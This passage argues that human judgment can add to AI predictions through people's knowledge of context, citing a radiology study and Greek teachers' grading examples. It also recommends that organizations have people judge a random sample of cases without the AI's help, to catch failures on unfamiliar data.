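People's knowledge of the context is a stronger reason to think human judgment can improve accuracy. The speech and text studies have not tested this directly, so the best evidence comes from medicine. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information about the patient's circumstances improved radiologists' judgments, while AI predictions did not improve them on average. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they already knew, and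 gave it too little weight. People may therefore have information the AI lacks and still combine it badly with the AI's prediction.

The Greek teachers gave examples of such knowledge. One asked whether an AI could take into account that a student had been ill or that the class had missed lessons. Another wrote about a girl who might have to marry at 12 if she failed the year. More accurate grading would not settle her case, because it depends partly on what a grade is for. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that AI systems can't work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

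Finally, people can help when an AI encounters unfamiliar data. Detectors that did well on standard tests did badly on home videos and new voices, and a chatbot could fail similarly when a new disease or a change in the law makes its training data outdated. A confidence score may not reveal the failure, and a reviewer who always sees the AI's answer first may not notice it either. So it makes sense for organizations to have people judge a random sample of cases without the AI's help, even when the AI is usually better, and to investigate if people and the AI start to disagree more often.
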